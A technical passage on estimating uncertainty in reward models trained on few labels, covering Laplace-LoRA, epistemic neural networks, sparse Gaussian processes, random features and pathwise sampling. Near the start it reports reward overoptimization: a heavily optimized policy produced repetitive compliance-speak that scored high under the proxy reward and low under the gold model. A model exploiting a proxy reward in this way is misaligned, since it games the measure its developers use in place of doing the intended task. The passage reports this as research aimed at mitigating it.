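The paper mistakenly prints a plus sign before the second term. With 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, $n$ could be as high as 12,500, which gives a divergence of 8.4. Picking the single best of the 20,000 pool episodes in the running example is slightly stronger selection, with a divergence of 8.9.

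The proxy reward always rose with $n$. The gold reward rose at first and then fell at very large $n$, because the selected answers exploited the proxy's errors. An appendix gives an extreme example from a policy heavily optimized against a proxy. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the policy wrote a long loop of phrases about ensuring transparency, integrity and compliance. The proxy gave this a reward of 7.1, while the gold model gave it −0.9.

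Yang and colleagues compared two penalties for uncertainty, where $\Lambda$ is the Laplace variance:

$$\tilde r = \hat r - k\sqrt{\Lambda} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde r = \hat r - k\Lambda.$$

Both penalties improved the gold reward, mostly at large $n$. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at small $n$ and held up better as $k$ was raised to 30. They describe the benefit as considerable but show it only as curves of normalized reward, so its size is hard to determine. In their conclusion, they also claim gains over ensembles and, in reinforcement learning, the highest gold reward when training had no KL penalty.

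The variance penalty may do better than the standard-deviation penalty because comparisons leave a constant undetermined. Suppose all answers to a prompt share an uncertain constant with variance 4, and two of the answers have individual variances of 0.25 and 1. The variance penalty differs by $0.75k$ between the two answers whatever the shared variance is. The standard-deviation penalty differs by only $0.17k$, compared with $0.5k$ without the shared constant.

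This test favours the method because the judge was a model that always gave the same verdict on the same comparison, there were thousands of training comparisons, and the test answers came from the same policy as the training answers.

### Later tests

The closest later studies of reward models didn't repeat the experiment. *RewardUQ* mentions Laplace-LoRA but doesn't test it. In its comparison, a Bayesian linear head on a general-purpose language model did worse than an ensemble of adapters, which can change the features. But on a network already trained as a reward model, the head scored best in most settings. Good features therefore removed much of the need for a posterior over the network's weights.

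Samplawski and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA itself on question answering with newer models. The table shows the expected calibration error on three sets of science questions, averaged over four training runs.

| Model and test | One adapter | Ten adapters | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, ARC-Easy | 0.168 | 0.118 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| 0.6 billion weights, ARC-Challenge | 0.363 | 0.245 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
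| 0.6 billion weights, OpenBookQA | 0.209 | 0.175 | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| 1.7 billion weights, ARC-Easy | 0.084 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.159 |
| 1.7 billion weights, ARC-Challenge | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.183 |
| 1.7 billion weights, OpenBookQA | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

Laplace-LoRA had lower error than the single adapter in five of the six rows but nearly twice the error in the other. Temperature scaling did better than Laplace-LoRA in five rows. However, it applies the same correction to every input, so it can't flag an unfamiliar episode, and it used between 299 and 570 validation questions here.

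Samplawski and colleagues are not neutral, since they also developed ScalaBL, a competitor to Laplace-LoRA. ScalaBL puts a posterior on only $r$ numbers per layer, which scale the directions of the adapter. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ScalaBL and criticizes Laplace-LoRA for its memory use, its extra low-rank approximation and its need for gradients at test time.

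### Where the approximation fails

The Gaussian is centered on one trained adapter. If one adapter rewards the block's position, another rewards the gripper's, and both fit the 40 labels, training finds only one of them. The Gaussian's variance reflects the other only if a straight-line change in the weights leads to it.

KFAC approximates the curvature by averaging the input and output-gradient covariances separately and then multiplying the averages, instead of averaging their products. This spreads information into directions that the labels provide no evidence about. Suppose two labels have perpendicular inputs and perpendicular output gradients. The exact curvature has two directions of strength 1, but KFAC gives four of strength ½. The posterior variance is then too large in the two labeled directions and too small in the other two.

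**Prior precision.** Yang and colleagues trained without weight decay, so the prior did not affect $\hat\theta$ and was applied only afterwards. They chose the prior precision $\lambda$ by maximizing an approximate marginal likelihood. Reimplementations should use the formula in the main text, because the printed algorithm adds the penalty on the weights instead of subtracting it and uses the inverse of the covariance in place of the covariance. Its objective would therefore grow without limit as $\lambda$ increases.

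In the tiny adapter, the linearized reward has a prior variance of 1.25, but the product $ab$ has a variance of 2.25. The linearization error is largest where the labels constrain the weights least, which is also where the variance matters most.

Yang and colleagues trained a model on elementary science questions, then tested it on unfamiliar questions from four subjects in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four choices per question. Laplace-LoRA cut the calibration error in law from 35% to 25%. But in three of the four subjects the negative log-likelihood was still between 1.50 and 1.74, worse than random guessing, which scores 1.39.

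### Tens of labels

The experiment closest to a budget of 40 labels is an active-learning test by Samplawski and colleagues. They started with ten labeled questions, each asking which formula produced a plotted curve, and added ten at a time. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had better likelihoods than the ordinary adapters. The researchers suspect that the small training sets gave Laplace-LoRA a poor curvature estimate, but they didn't test this. In another experiment, Bayesian methods as a group helped most on the small training sets, which ranged from 160 to about 10,000 questions across the experiment. Neither experiment involved a reward model.

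What follows is reasoning from the formulas, not experimental evidence.

With success marks or comparisons, a flexible network can fit all 40 labels almost perfectly, and the curvature then falls almost to zero. A comparison fitted at $p = 0.8$ contributes a weight of 0.16 to $F$, and one fitted at 0.999 contributes 0.001. The model ends up nearly as uncertain about the labeled episodes as about the rest of the pool. This may have happened in the active-learning test, where 1,000 training steps in batches of four would pass over ten labels 400 times. Training with the weight decay that matches $\lambda$ limits the problem. Numerical ratings avoid this problem, since their weight is $1/\sigma_n^2$ however well the network fits, but the network can still memorize the expert's errors.

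The block approximation becomes unnecessary. Stack the 40 gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$ and put the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$, or $1/\sigma_n^2$ for ratings, on the diagonal of a matrix $P$. The exact variance of the linearized model is then

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[g^\top g - g^\top G^\top\left(\lambda P^{-1} + GG^\top\right)^{-1} G g\right].$$

The only matrix to invert is 40 by 40, and storing $G$ for 6 million adapter weights takes about a gigabyte. The model is a Gaussian process with kernel $g(x)^\top g(x')/\lambda$, so the checks on lengthscale and noise have counterparts here.

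The prior precision is harder to estimate. With $\hat\theta$ and $F$ held fixed, the marginal likelihood peaks at $\lambda = \gamma/\|\hat\theta\|^2$, where $\gamma$ is the number of directions that the labels determine, at most 40. LoRA software usually starts $A$ at random values, which training on 40 labels would barely change, so $\|\hat\theta\|$ would mostly reflect the random start. Centring the prior on the starting weights avoids this.

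Holding out a fifth of 40 labels leaves only eight to set $\lambda$. Leaving out one label at a time uses all 40, but it takes 40 training runs. Samplawski and colleagues report 5 to 20 minutes per run, so this would take 3 to 13 hours on one GPU.

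## Training an epistemic neural network as the reward model

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network and estimates how much its weights could have differed. An epistemic neural network (ENN) is instead trained from the start to represent many reward functions. It takes the episode and a second, random input called the epistemic index. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term.

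### The epistemic index

The reward model is a function $r_\theta(x, z)$, where $x$ is an episode or step, $\theta$ are the weights, and $z$ is an index drawn from a fixed distribution. Each draw of $z$ gives one reward function over the whole pool. If an episode's reward varies a lot with $z$, the labels have not determined that reward.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes an ensemble as the special case of an ENN in which $z$ is drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to $K$ and picks the member, so $r_\theta(x, z) = r_{\theta_z}(x)$. A Bayesian linear head is also an ENN, where $z$ is a vector of 512 standard normal numbers and the reward is $(\bar w + Lz) \cdot x$ with $LL^\top = S$. Osband and colleagues prove that every Bayesian neural network can be written as an ENN, but that some ENNs match no distribution over the original network's weights.

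All the steps of an episode have to share one index. Suppose each step reward has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the errors are perfectly correlated across all 100 steps. With a single index, the episode's total has a standard deviation of 1, but drawing a new index at every step would give 0.1.

### Joint predictions

Suppose the pool holds two nearly identical episodes, A and B, in which the robot leaves the block balanced on the rim of the box. The table shows the probability of a success mark under two reward models, each with four equally likely index values.

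| Index | First model, A | First model, B | Second model, A | Second model, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both models give each episode an average success probability of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across the indices. The models differ in their joint predictions, the probabilities they give to combinations of marks. The chance of two successes is the product of the two probabilities for each index, averaged over the indices, which is 0.41 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. If the expert marks A a success, the first model's probability for B rises to 0.82, while the second's stays at 0.50. The first model is the sensible one here because the episodes are nearly identical, but the second would be if they were unrelated.

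The usual log loss, computed on one mark at a time, can't distinguish the two models. If the expert marks both episodes as successes, the loss on each mark is 0.69 under either model, but the joint loss on the pair is 0.89 under the first and 1.39 under the second. Osband and colleagues prove that a model with a small loss on single predictions can still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, whereas a small joint loss leads to nearly optimal decisions.

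In a log with 1,000 near-copies of one episode, where each reward has a standard deviation of 1, the average reward has a standard deviation of 0.03 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are shared. The errors are shared when a policy learns to repeat one behaviour, because each repetition has the same error in its reward.

### The epinet

A full ensemble multiplies the computation by the number of members. Osband and colleagues avoid this with an epinet, a small network added to a conventional one:

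$$f_\theta(x, z) = \underbrace{\mu_\zeta(x)}_{\text{base network}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L_\eta(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{trained part}} + \underbrace{\sigma^P(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{fixed random prior}}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is a set of features from the base network, such as its last hidden layer, and the index $z$ is a vector of standard normal numbers. The base network runs once per input, and only the two small parts run again for each new index. The prior part has fixed random weights, and the trained part starts with outputs close to zero. Training the epinet does not change the features, which the researchers found gave more reliable results on new data.

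A linear example shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose each episode has two features and the prior part is $z_1 x_1 + z_2 x_2$, so that a typical reward has a standard deviation of about 1 before training. The expert gives the episode $(1, 0)$ a rating of 1, with no error. To fit this rating at every index, the trained part must output $-z_1$ there, which cancels the prior part, while the base network supplies the 1. This rating doesn't constrain the $z_2$ term, so the trained part doesn't learn to cancel it. An episode at $(0, 1)$ therefore keeps its standard deviation of 1, and one at $(0.8, 0.6)$ gets a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, both of which match the exact posterior.

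Osband and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. If training also adds index-dependent noise to the ratings, the epinet's predictions converge to those of exact Bayesian regression as the number of index dimensions grows.

On ImageNet, attaching an epinet with a 30-dimensional index to a frozen image classifier hardly changed the quality of single predictions. The joint predictions were better than those of an ensemble of 100 classifiers, although the combined model had fewer parameters than two of those classifiers.

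Their ImageNet prior also included several small random networks that took the image directly as input. Unlike a Bayesian linear head, a prior network that takes the recording as input can give different rewards to episodes with the same frozen features. But it would also give different rewards to two recordings that differ only in lighting, so the extra uncertainty may not be about anything the expert cares about.

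### The reward-model loss

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, trained an ENN as a reward model on comparisons. If $A_j$ is the preferred answer in comparison $j$, $B_j$ the other, and $s$ the logistic function, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda \|\theta - \tilde\theta\| + \mathbb{E}_z \sum_j -\ln s\big(r_\theta(A_j, z) - r_\theta(B_j, z)\big).$$

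The second term is the Bradley–Terry cross-entropy, averaged over indices. Because the average is outside the logarithm, each sampled reward function has to explain the labels by itself. The first term pulls the weights towards $\tilde\theta$, the random values they had before training. (The printed formula leaves out the square on the distance, which a Gaussian prior requires.)

Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead, which removes all disagreement between ensemble members if the model is linear. Suppose each member has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and the only label is a rating $y$ that depends on the first weight alone and has noise variance 0.1. Under weight decay, every member ends with a first weight of $10y/11$ and a second weight of 0, whatever its starting point, so all members make the same prediction for every episode in the pool.

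With the pull towards the starting weights, member $m$ ends with a first weight of $(10y + \tilde\theta_m)/11$ and a second weight equal to its random starting value. If the starting values are drawn from the prior, the second weight still has a standard deviation of 1 across members, as it should when no label involves it. The pull therefore acts as a prior, because each member starts as a sample from the prior and the penalty keeps it near that sample unless the labels justify moving away.

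But the first weight has a standard deviation of only 0.09, while the exact posterior gives 0.30. The members all fit the same rating, so their spread doesn't reflect that the expert might have given a slightly different one. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proves that adding separate random noise to each member's labels, with the same variance as the expert's errors, corrects this exactly in linear regression. The 2024 loss has no such noise, so it would tend to understate uncertainty about labeled episodes and others close to them.

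Comparisons have no numerical ratings to perturb, but each ensemble member can instead ignore a random subset of the labels. In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ignoring half the labels made ensembles of ten perform worse. Ignoring 10% or 25% helped when the researchers had corrupted a quarter of the labels in half the classes. An expert who judges dropped blocks reliably but neat folding erratically might produce similarly uneven errors. At those two rates, each member would ignore four or ten of 40 labels.

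### Forty thousand simulated comparisons

The 2024 study asked whether uncertainty helps to choose which comparisons to request. The reward model consisted of ten small networks on frozen features from Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and the index picked one of the ten. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 answers and the algorithm sent two to a simulated rater. The study compared four ways to choose them:

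- Passive collection takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers that score highly under a single ordinary reward model.
- Infomax takes the pair for which the predicted choice varies most across indices.
- Double Thompson sampling draws an index and takes the best answer under it, then draws more until one prefers a different answer.

Each batch contained 32 requests. Infomax did very well early but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, possibly because it kept selecting answers already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling finished best and needed about 3,000 comparisons to match what passive collection achieved with 30,000.

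Dwaracherla and colleagues also compared the ENN with an ordinary reward model after training each on 40,000 comparisons. The two models had similar losses on single predictions, but the ENN had a much lower joint loss. The test picks two queries at random and then draws repeatedly from just those two, because randomly chosen queries are nearly independent and would hide this difference.

The rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. It sampled its choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, which the loss also assumes. When a question was repeated, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time on average. The researchers compare it to a pool of raters who disagree with each other, which is probably noisier than one careful expert.

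### A reward model with nine billion parameters

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Gemma, an openly available Google language model, with about nine billion parameters. The index runs from 0 to 100. At index 0, the model gives a single best estimate from a small network on top of the language model. Every other index adds the outputs of its own two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that training adjusts. The fixed networks replace the pull towards the starting weights. The 200 extra networks add well under 5% to the parameter count, and training them does not change the language model's weights.

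For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and the pair whose predicted choice varies most across indices 1 to 100 goes to the simulated rater. One prompt asked for the sentiment of a remark about the water in vegetables. The chosen pair was "positive" and "Neutral", while the pair with the least variation was two wordings of "positive". The reward model had not yet been trained on any labels, so this sensible choice came entirely from random networks applied to a pretrained model's features.

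Asghari and colleagues report that their algorithm, using fewer than 20,000 comparisons, matched an offline baseline trained on 200,000. Uncertainty estimates account for only part of this improvement. The algorithm also updates the policy and reward model after every batch, and a version that did this without uncertainty estimates already did much better than the baseline.

They also project that with a million labeled comparisons, their method would match what the baseline achieves with a billion. This is a guess, because it comes from fitting a two-parameter curve to each method's results and extending it, in the baseline's case from 200,000 comparisons to a billion. The rater was again simulated with the Bradley–Terry formula.

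### Down to 40 labels

In both studies, the savings depended on collecting new comparisons as the model learned. In the running example the expert has already answered, so an ENN can help only through its uncertainty estimates. There is little evidence that these are useful at 40 labels. The 2024 learning curves cover 32 and 64 comparisons, but the joint losses were measured using all 40,000.

The nearest evidence comes from toy problems. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) generated yes-or-no classification problems with two input features and between 1 and 1,000 training points. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) relative to the true probabilities, for one prediction and for ten joint predictions.

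| Method | One prediction | Ten joint predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.122 | 0.947 |

An ordinary ensemble was barely better than a single network, and random priors accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The benefit was largest with few training points. The 2022 study also included training sets of 10 and 100 photographs, but averaged their results with those from sets of 1,000 and 50,000. On that average, random priors again greatly improved the joint predictions.

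The toy problems favour the method because random networks generated the data, which makes a random network close to the correct prior. An expert's opinion of a robot may not fit that prior. The researchers also tuned each method's settings on this loss, with unlimited data to test on. They say 100 points may already be a lot for two features. Having 40 labels for 512 features is a much sparser problem.

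The form of the prior can matter too. Muhammad and Lahlou (2025), in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, added epinets to a policy that had to find four high-reward regions on a grid. On a 16 by 16 grid with 32,000 training trajectories, the usual epinet did about as badly as no epinet. A version whose prior used one randomly chosen network instead of a weighted sum of several found all four regions.

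With 40 labels, most of the disagreement between indices on the pool will come from the random networks. To check this, one can compute the variance of each episode's score across indices before and after training on the 40 labels, then divide the new variance by the old one. In the earlier linear example with 512 independent features, the ratio was 0.93 for a new episode. If the ratio is near that value for most of the pool, the model has learned almost nothing about the pool from the labels, and the scale of the random networks sets the reported uncertainty, as the prior precision does for a linear head.

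The scale therefore has to be set before training, so that the untrained networks' scores for whole episodes vary about as much as the expert's ratings. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried scales of 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the one that performed best, which required a simulated rater that could supply unlimited labels. If the head is linear and the labels are ratings, the posterior can be computed exactly without random networks. An epinet makes more sense for a nonlinear head, and the obvious baseline is a Gaussian process on the same features, because its lengthscale and amplitude are easier to inspect than the behavior of a random network.

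## Scoring a large pool at acceptable cost

Most of the computation in the running example comes from the two million steps in the pool and from kernels that compare episodes step by step. Fitting the Gaussian process adds little, because the factorization for 40 labels takes a laptop microseconds. Gaussian processes have a reputation for being slow because fitting one to $n$ labels takes a number of operations proportional to $n^3$. *Gaussian Processes for Big Data* (Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence, 2013) notes that for many years, a dataset of more than a few thousand points counted as large.

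### Counting the operations

The sum kernel takes 10,000 step-kernel evaluations per pair of episodes. The 40 by 40 matrix has 820 distinct entries, so building it takes 8.2 million evaluations, which is far more work than factorizing it.

To score the pool, the software compares each of the two million steps with the 4,000 labeled ones, which takes 8 billion kernel evaluations. With 512 features, one evaluation of a squared-exponential kernel takes about 512 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition), so the total is about 4 trillion. A graphics processor that sustains a trillion multiply-adds per second takes about four seconds. A plain Python loop that takes a microsecond per evaluation takes more than two hours.

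Memory is a problem only if the software stores a kernel value for every pair of pool and labeled steps, which takes 64 GB at 8 bytes per value. The posterior formulas require only the sum of these values over each labeled episode, so storing 40 numbers per pool step is enough and takes 640 MB. Computing the variance of a pool episode's total reward also requires its prior variance, which adds 10,000 kernel evaluations to the 400,000 that compare the episode with the labeled ones.

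Means and variances are enough to rank episodes or penalize uncertain ones, but comparing two episodes or averaging over many also requires their covariances. A joint covariance matrix over the 20,000 episodes takes 3.2 GB. Filling it takes about 2 trillion kernel evaluations, or 17 minutes at the same speed, and factorizing it takes about another second. This is practical if one needs only the episode totals.

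A policy learner needs a reward for each step, but a joint covariance matrix over all two million steps takes 32 TB. Even if it fit in memory, factorizing it would take about two weeks at a trillion operations per second. Novoseller and colleagues could draw exact samples of whole reward functions because their environments were tiny. They divided Mountain Car into a 10 by 10 grid with three actions, so the covariance matrix had 300 rows and took less than a megabyte.

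### Sparse Gaussian processes

A sparse Gaussian process summarizes the labels with the function's values at $m$ chosen inputs, the inducing points. *A Tutorial on Sparse Gaussian Processes and Variational Inference* (2020) describes them as pseudo-training examples. Let $u$ be the vector of function values at those points. The approximate posterior has the form

$$q(f, u) = p(f \mid u)\, q(u),$$

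so the labels affect the rest of the function only through the distribution $q(u)$.

Titsias (2009), in *Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes*, chose the inducing points by maximizing a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood:

$$\log p(y) \ge \log \mathcal{N}(y \mid 0,\, Q + \sigma_n^2 I) - \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2} \mathrm{Tr}(K - Q), \qquad Q = K_{nm} K_{mm}^{-1} K_{mn}.$$

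Here $K_{mm}$ holds the kernel values between inducing points, and $K_{nm}$ holds those between labeled inputs and inducing points. The matrix $Q$ is the part of the labeled rewards' covariance that the inducing points capture. The trace is the variance they miss, and the bound is exact when the trace is zero. The amount of computation is proportional to $nm^2$ instead of $n^3$.

In the earlier example, with a rating of $-1$ at $x = 0$ and $+1$ at $x = 2$, a single inducing point at $x = 1$ gives a bound of −16.9 on the log marginal likelihood, whose true value is −3.0. At $x = 2$ the model predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.68, instead of the exact 0.90 and 0.09, because one value midway between the ratings can't represent their difference. With inducing points at 0 and 2, the bound and the predictions are exact.

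An extended version of the 2009 paper *Variational Model Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression* reports how many inducing points the method needs. On 200 training examples with one input, 15 inducing points gave a bound on the log marginal likelihood of −55.571, against a true value of −55.565. An older objective without the trace term fitted the noise when only 20 of the examples were kept. On a dataset of 455 Boston houses, the method needed about 200 inducing points to match the full model closely.

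Hensman and colleagues rewrote the bound as a sum with one term per label, so training can use small batches. On 65,000 British apartment prices, their method with 800 inducing points had a mean squared error of 0.426, compared with 0.502 for ordinary Gaussian processes fitted to random subsets of 1,200. It also handles success marks, because each label then needs only a one-dimensional integral. The method doesn't speed up fitting 40 labels, which is already fast.

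Inducing points can still reduce the computation needed for scoring, depending on where they are placed. Hensman and colleagues note that the approximation is exact with one inducing point at every training input, but that this saves no computation. The counterpart for episode labels is to use the 40 episode totals as inducing variables. Lázaro-Gredilla and Figueiras-Vidal introduced inducing variables that are not function values at inputs in *Inter-Domain Gaussian Processes for Sparse Inference Using Inducing Features* (2009). The same formulas hold for any bounded linear functional of the function, such as a sum over steps (*Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression*, 2022). The 40 totals give the exact posterior, but each pool step must still be compared with all 4,000 labeled steps.

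Choosing, say, 200 of the 4,000 labeled steps as inducing points saves time because each pool step then takes 200 kernel evaluations instead of 4,000. Moving the points freely would mean optimizing 102,400 coordinates, and Titsias suggests choosing them from the training inputs when there are many dimensions. He adds them one at a time and proves that an extra point never lowers the bound. With episode labels, the trace becomes the leftover variance of the 40 episode totals, so one can keep adding steps until the average leftover variance is well below the noise variance.

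Whether 200 steps are enough depends on how repetitive the episodes are. Consecutive video frames often look alike, which helps. But Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017) caution in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* that sparse methods have mostly proved useful when the input has few dimensions and the data are redundant.

Inducing points belong near the labels, even though the predictions are needed across the pool. An inducing point that is uncorrelated with every label is wasted, because the best $q(u)$ there is the prior, and the predicted variance is the prior variance with or without it. *On Sparse Variational Methods and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence between Stochastic Processes* (Matthews, Hensman and colleagues, 2016) shows that the method minimizes the divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors over whole functions, so a good fit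 at the labels carries over to unlabeled episodes.

### Random Fourier features

Instead of summarizing the labels, one can approximate the kernel itself. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replace it with an inner product of finite random vectors. For a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale $\ell$ and amplitude $\sigma_f$, the construction is as follows:

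1. Draw $D$ random vectors $\omega_i$, each with 512 independent normal entries of standard deviation $1/\ell$, and $D$ random phases $b_i$ between 0 and $2\pi$.
2. Turn each step $\phi$ into a vector $z(\phi)$ with entries $z_i(\phi) = \sigma_f \sqrt{2/D}\, \cos(\omega_i \cdot \phi + b_i)$.
3. Use $z(\phi) \cdot z(\phi')$ in place of $k(\phi, \phi')$.

This works because the average of $\cos(\omega \cdot (\phi - \phi'))$ over the random $\omega$ equals the kernel's correlation. Other kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs need a different distribution for $\omega$. For two dissimilar steps, the error in the correlation is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$ with $D$ features, or 0.022 with 2,000.

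The reward is now linear in the random features, $r(\phi) = w \cdot z(\phi)$, where the weights have independent standard normal priors. An episode's total is therefore

$$R_i = \sum_t w \cdot z(\phi_{i,t}) = w \cdot Z_i, \qquad Z_i = \sum_t z(\phi_{i,t}).$$

Each episode's vector $Z_i$ is the sum of the feature vectors of its steps, and the covariance of two episodes is the inner product $Z_i \cdot Z_j$. This takes 2,000 multiplications instead of 10,000 kernel evaluations. The posterior comes from the formulas for the Bayesian linear head, with $Z_i$ in place of the episode's features and a prior precision of 1. To find the variance of a policy's average reward over 1,000 episodes, it is enough to add up their 1,000 vectors.

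Rahimi and Recht state that the computation needed to evaluate the model at one input is proportional to $D + d$, where $d$ is the number of original features. This omits the projection onto the random vectors, which takes $D \times d$ multiplications, or about a million per step here with 2,000 random features. Comparing a step with all 4,000 labeled steps takes two million, so 2,000 random features only halve the computation, and 4,000 save nothing. The saving would be large with thousands of labeled episodes. Le, Sarlós and Smola's Fastfood method speeds up the projection by replacing the random matrix with a product of diagonal matrices and Hadamard matrices (whose entries are all 1 or −1). With 2,048 features, the Hadamard transforms take roughly 37,000 additions per step.

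Random features have a mixed record on accuracy. In Rahimi and Recht's experiments on the Adult census dataset, 500 features gave 14.9% error after nine seconds of training, while an exact method took seven minutes to reach 15.1%. On the Forest Cover dataset, 5,000 features gave 11.6% error, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. Rahimi and Recht explain that Fourier features suit tasks that rely on interpolation and do worse where the model has to memorize many examples. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) found that random features did worse than exact sampling on high-dimensional problems and 4,096 features worked better than 1,024. Its tests had up to 100 inputs, far fewer than 512.

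### Variance starvation

A model with $D$ random features has only $D$ weights, and each label reduces the uncertainty about them. If there are about as many labels as features, little uncertainty remains, even far from the labels. Wang and colleagues call this variance starvation. When they approximated a one-dimensional Gaussian process with 1,000 features, the confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations, worse with 1,000 and worse again with 5,000.

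Suppose 40 labeled episodes are unrelated, each has a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. An unfamiliar episode should keep its variance of 1, but the random-feature approximation reduces it to about 0.98 with 2,000 features, 0.65 with 100, and 0.27 with 40. With 2,000 features, starvation is therefore mild for 40 episode labels, but it would be severe if the expert labeled every step, because 4,000 unrelated step labels would reduce the variance to about 0.08.

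The error is larger in the mean than in the variance. The missing 0.02 of variance corresponds to a random error in the predicted reward with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so an unfamiliar episode that should score 0 may score 0.13 or −0.2, depending on which random vectors the software drew. Errors of that size can change which episodes are selected when picking the best few of 20,000.

### Pathwise sampling

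Pathwise sampling corrects both errors and gives consistent rewards for all two million steps. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, trace starvation to the use of Fourier features for the posterior. Those features represent a kernel that looks the same everywhere, but a posterior is narrow near the labels and wide elsewhere. So they use random features only to draw a function from the prior, and correct that function with the exact kernel:

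$$\tilde r(\phi) = w \cdot z(\phi) + c(\phi)^\top (K_R + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} (y - Zw - \varepsilon).$$

The weights $w$ are a fresh draw from the prior, the rows of $Z$ are the labeled episodes' vectors $Z_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw of 40 rating errors. The vector $c(\phi)$ holds the exact covariances between the step and the 40 episode totals. The last bracket is the difference between the expert's actual ratings and the ratings the random function would have produced.

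For the two earlier ratings of $-1$ at $x = 0$ and $+1$ at $x = 2$, suppose a prior draw has the values 0.5 at 0, 0.2 at 2 and −1.3 at 5, and the simulated errors are 0.1 and −0.2. The gaps are then $-1 - 0.5 - 0.1 = -1.6$ and $1 - 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0$. The corrected function is −0.94 at 0 and 1.09 at 2, close to the ratings, but −1.29 at 5, almost unchanged. Another prior draw would end near the same values at 0 and 2 but could be anywhere within the prior's range at 5.

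The average over many draws equals the exact posterior mean, because the correction uses the exact kernel. Far from the labels, $c(\phi)$ goes to zero and the draw returns to the prior, so only the error in the approximate prior remains.

Geostatisticians call the formula Matheron's rule, after Georges Matheron. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) quotes a 2005 tribute, according to which he never published it because he considered it an immediate consequence of known results. The approach has since become more widely used in machine learning, according to *The Ensemble Kalman Update is an Empirical Matheron Update* (2025).

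Pathwise sampling saves computation in the prior draw. According to *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), drawing a random function directly at $N$ points takes a number of operations proportional to $N^3$, but with precomputed features the number is proportional to $N$. When Wilson and colleagues simulated a model neuron with uncertain dynamics, the older approach took 10 hours and pathwise sampling took 20 seconds, with similar accuracy. They also measured the distance between the sampled and exact posteriors at 1,024 test points, over 64 trials. As the number of training points grew, plain random features became less accurate, while pathwise sampling stayed as accurate or improved.

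In the running example, a draw consists of 2,000 weights and 40 correction coefficients. Once the software has computed $z(\phi)$ and $c(\phi)$ for a step, each draw takes 2,040 multiplications. Storing $z(\phi)$ for the whole pool would take 32 GB, so it is better to draw, say, 100 functions first and evaluate them all in a single pass. Storing the 100 rewards per step for the whole pool takes 1.6 GB. The same weights and coefficients can later score episodes from a newly trained policy, consistently with the pool's existing scores.

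*Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) notes that the method generalizes easily to success marks and comparisons. The software draws the labeled episodes' rewards from the approximate posterior, such as the Laplace one, and substitutes them for $y$. It omits $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma_n^2$ from the formula because the drawn values are rewards, not noisy ratings.

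### The costs side by side

The table gives approximate multiply-adds for scoring a 100-step episode, not counting the one pass of the frozen network that produces the features. The estimates are for 200 inducing steps, 2,000 random features and adapters with 6 million weights that give one score per episode. The ENN is an epinet made of two networks with 50 hidden units each, evaluated at 100 indices. The last column gives the multiply-adds for each additional reward function once the features and covariances are available.

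| Model | Fit to 40 labels | Mean and variance of one episode | One consistent reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP, sum kernel | 4.2 billion | 210 million | 32 TB of memory for all steps; pathwise, 0.2 million per episode |
| Sparse GP | 0.4 billion | 15 million | Same memory; pathwise, 0.2 million per episode |
| Random features | 4.1 billion | 100 million | 0.2 million per episode |
| Linear head | 11 million | 0.3 million | 0.05 million per episode |
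| Laplace-LoRA | One training run and 40 gradients | A backward pass and 240 million | One pass with derivatives per episode |
| ENN | One training run of a small head | 540 million | 5 million per episode |
| Five-member ensemble | Five training runs | Four extra passes | Nothing more, but only five exist |

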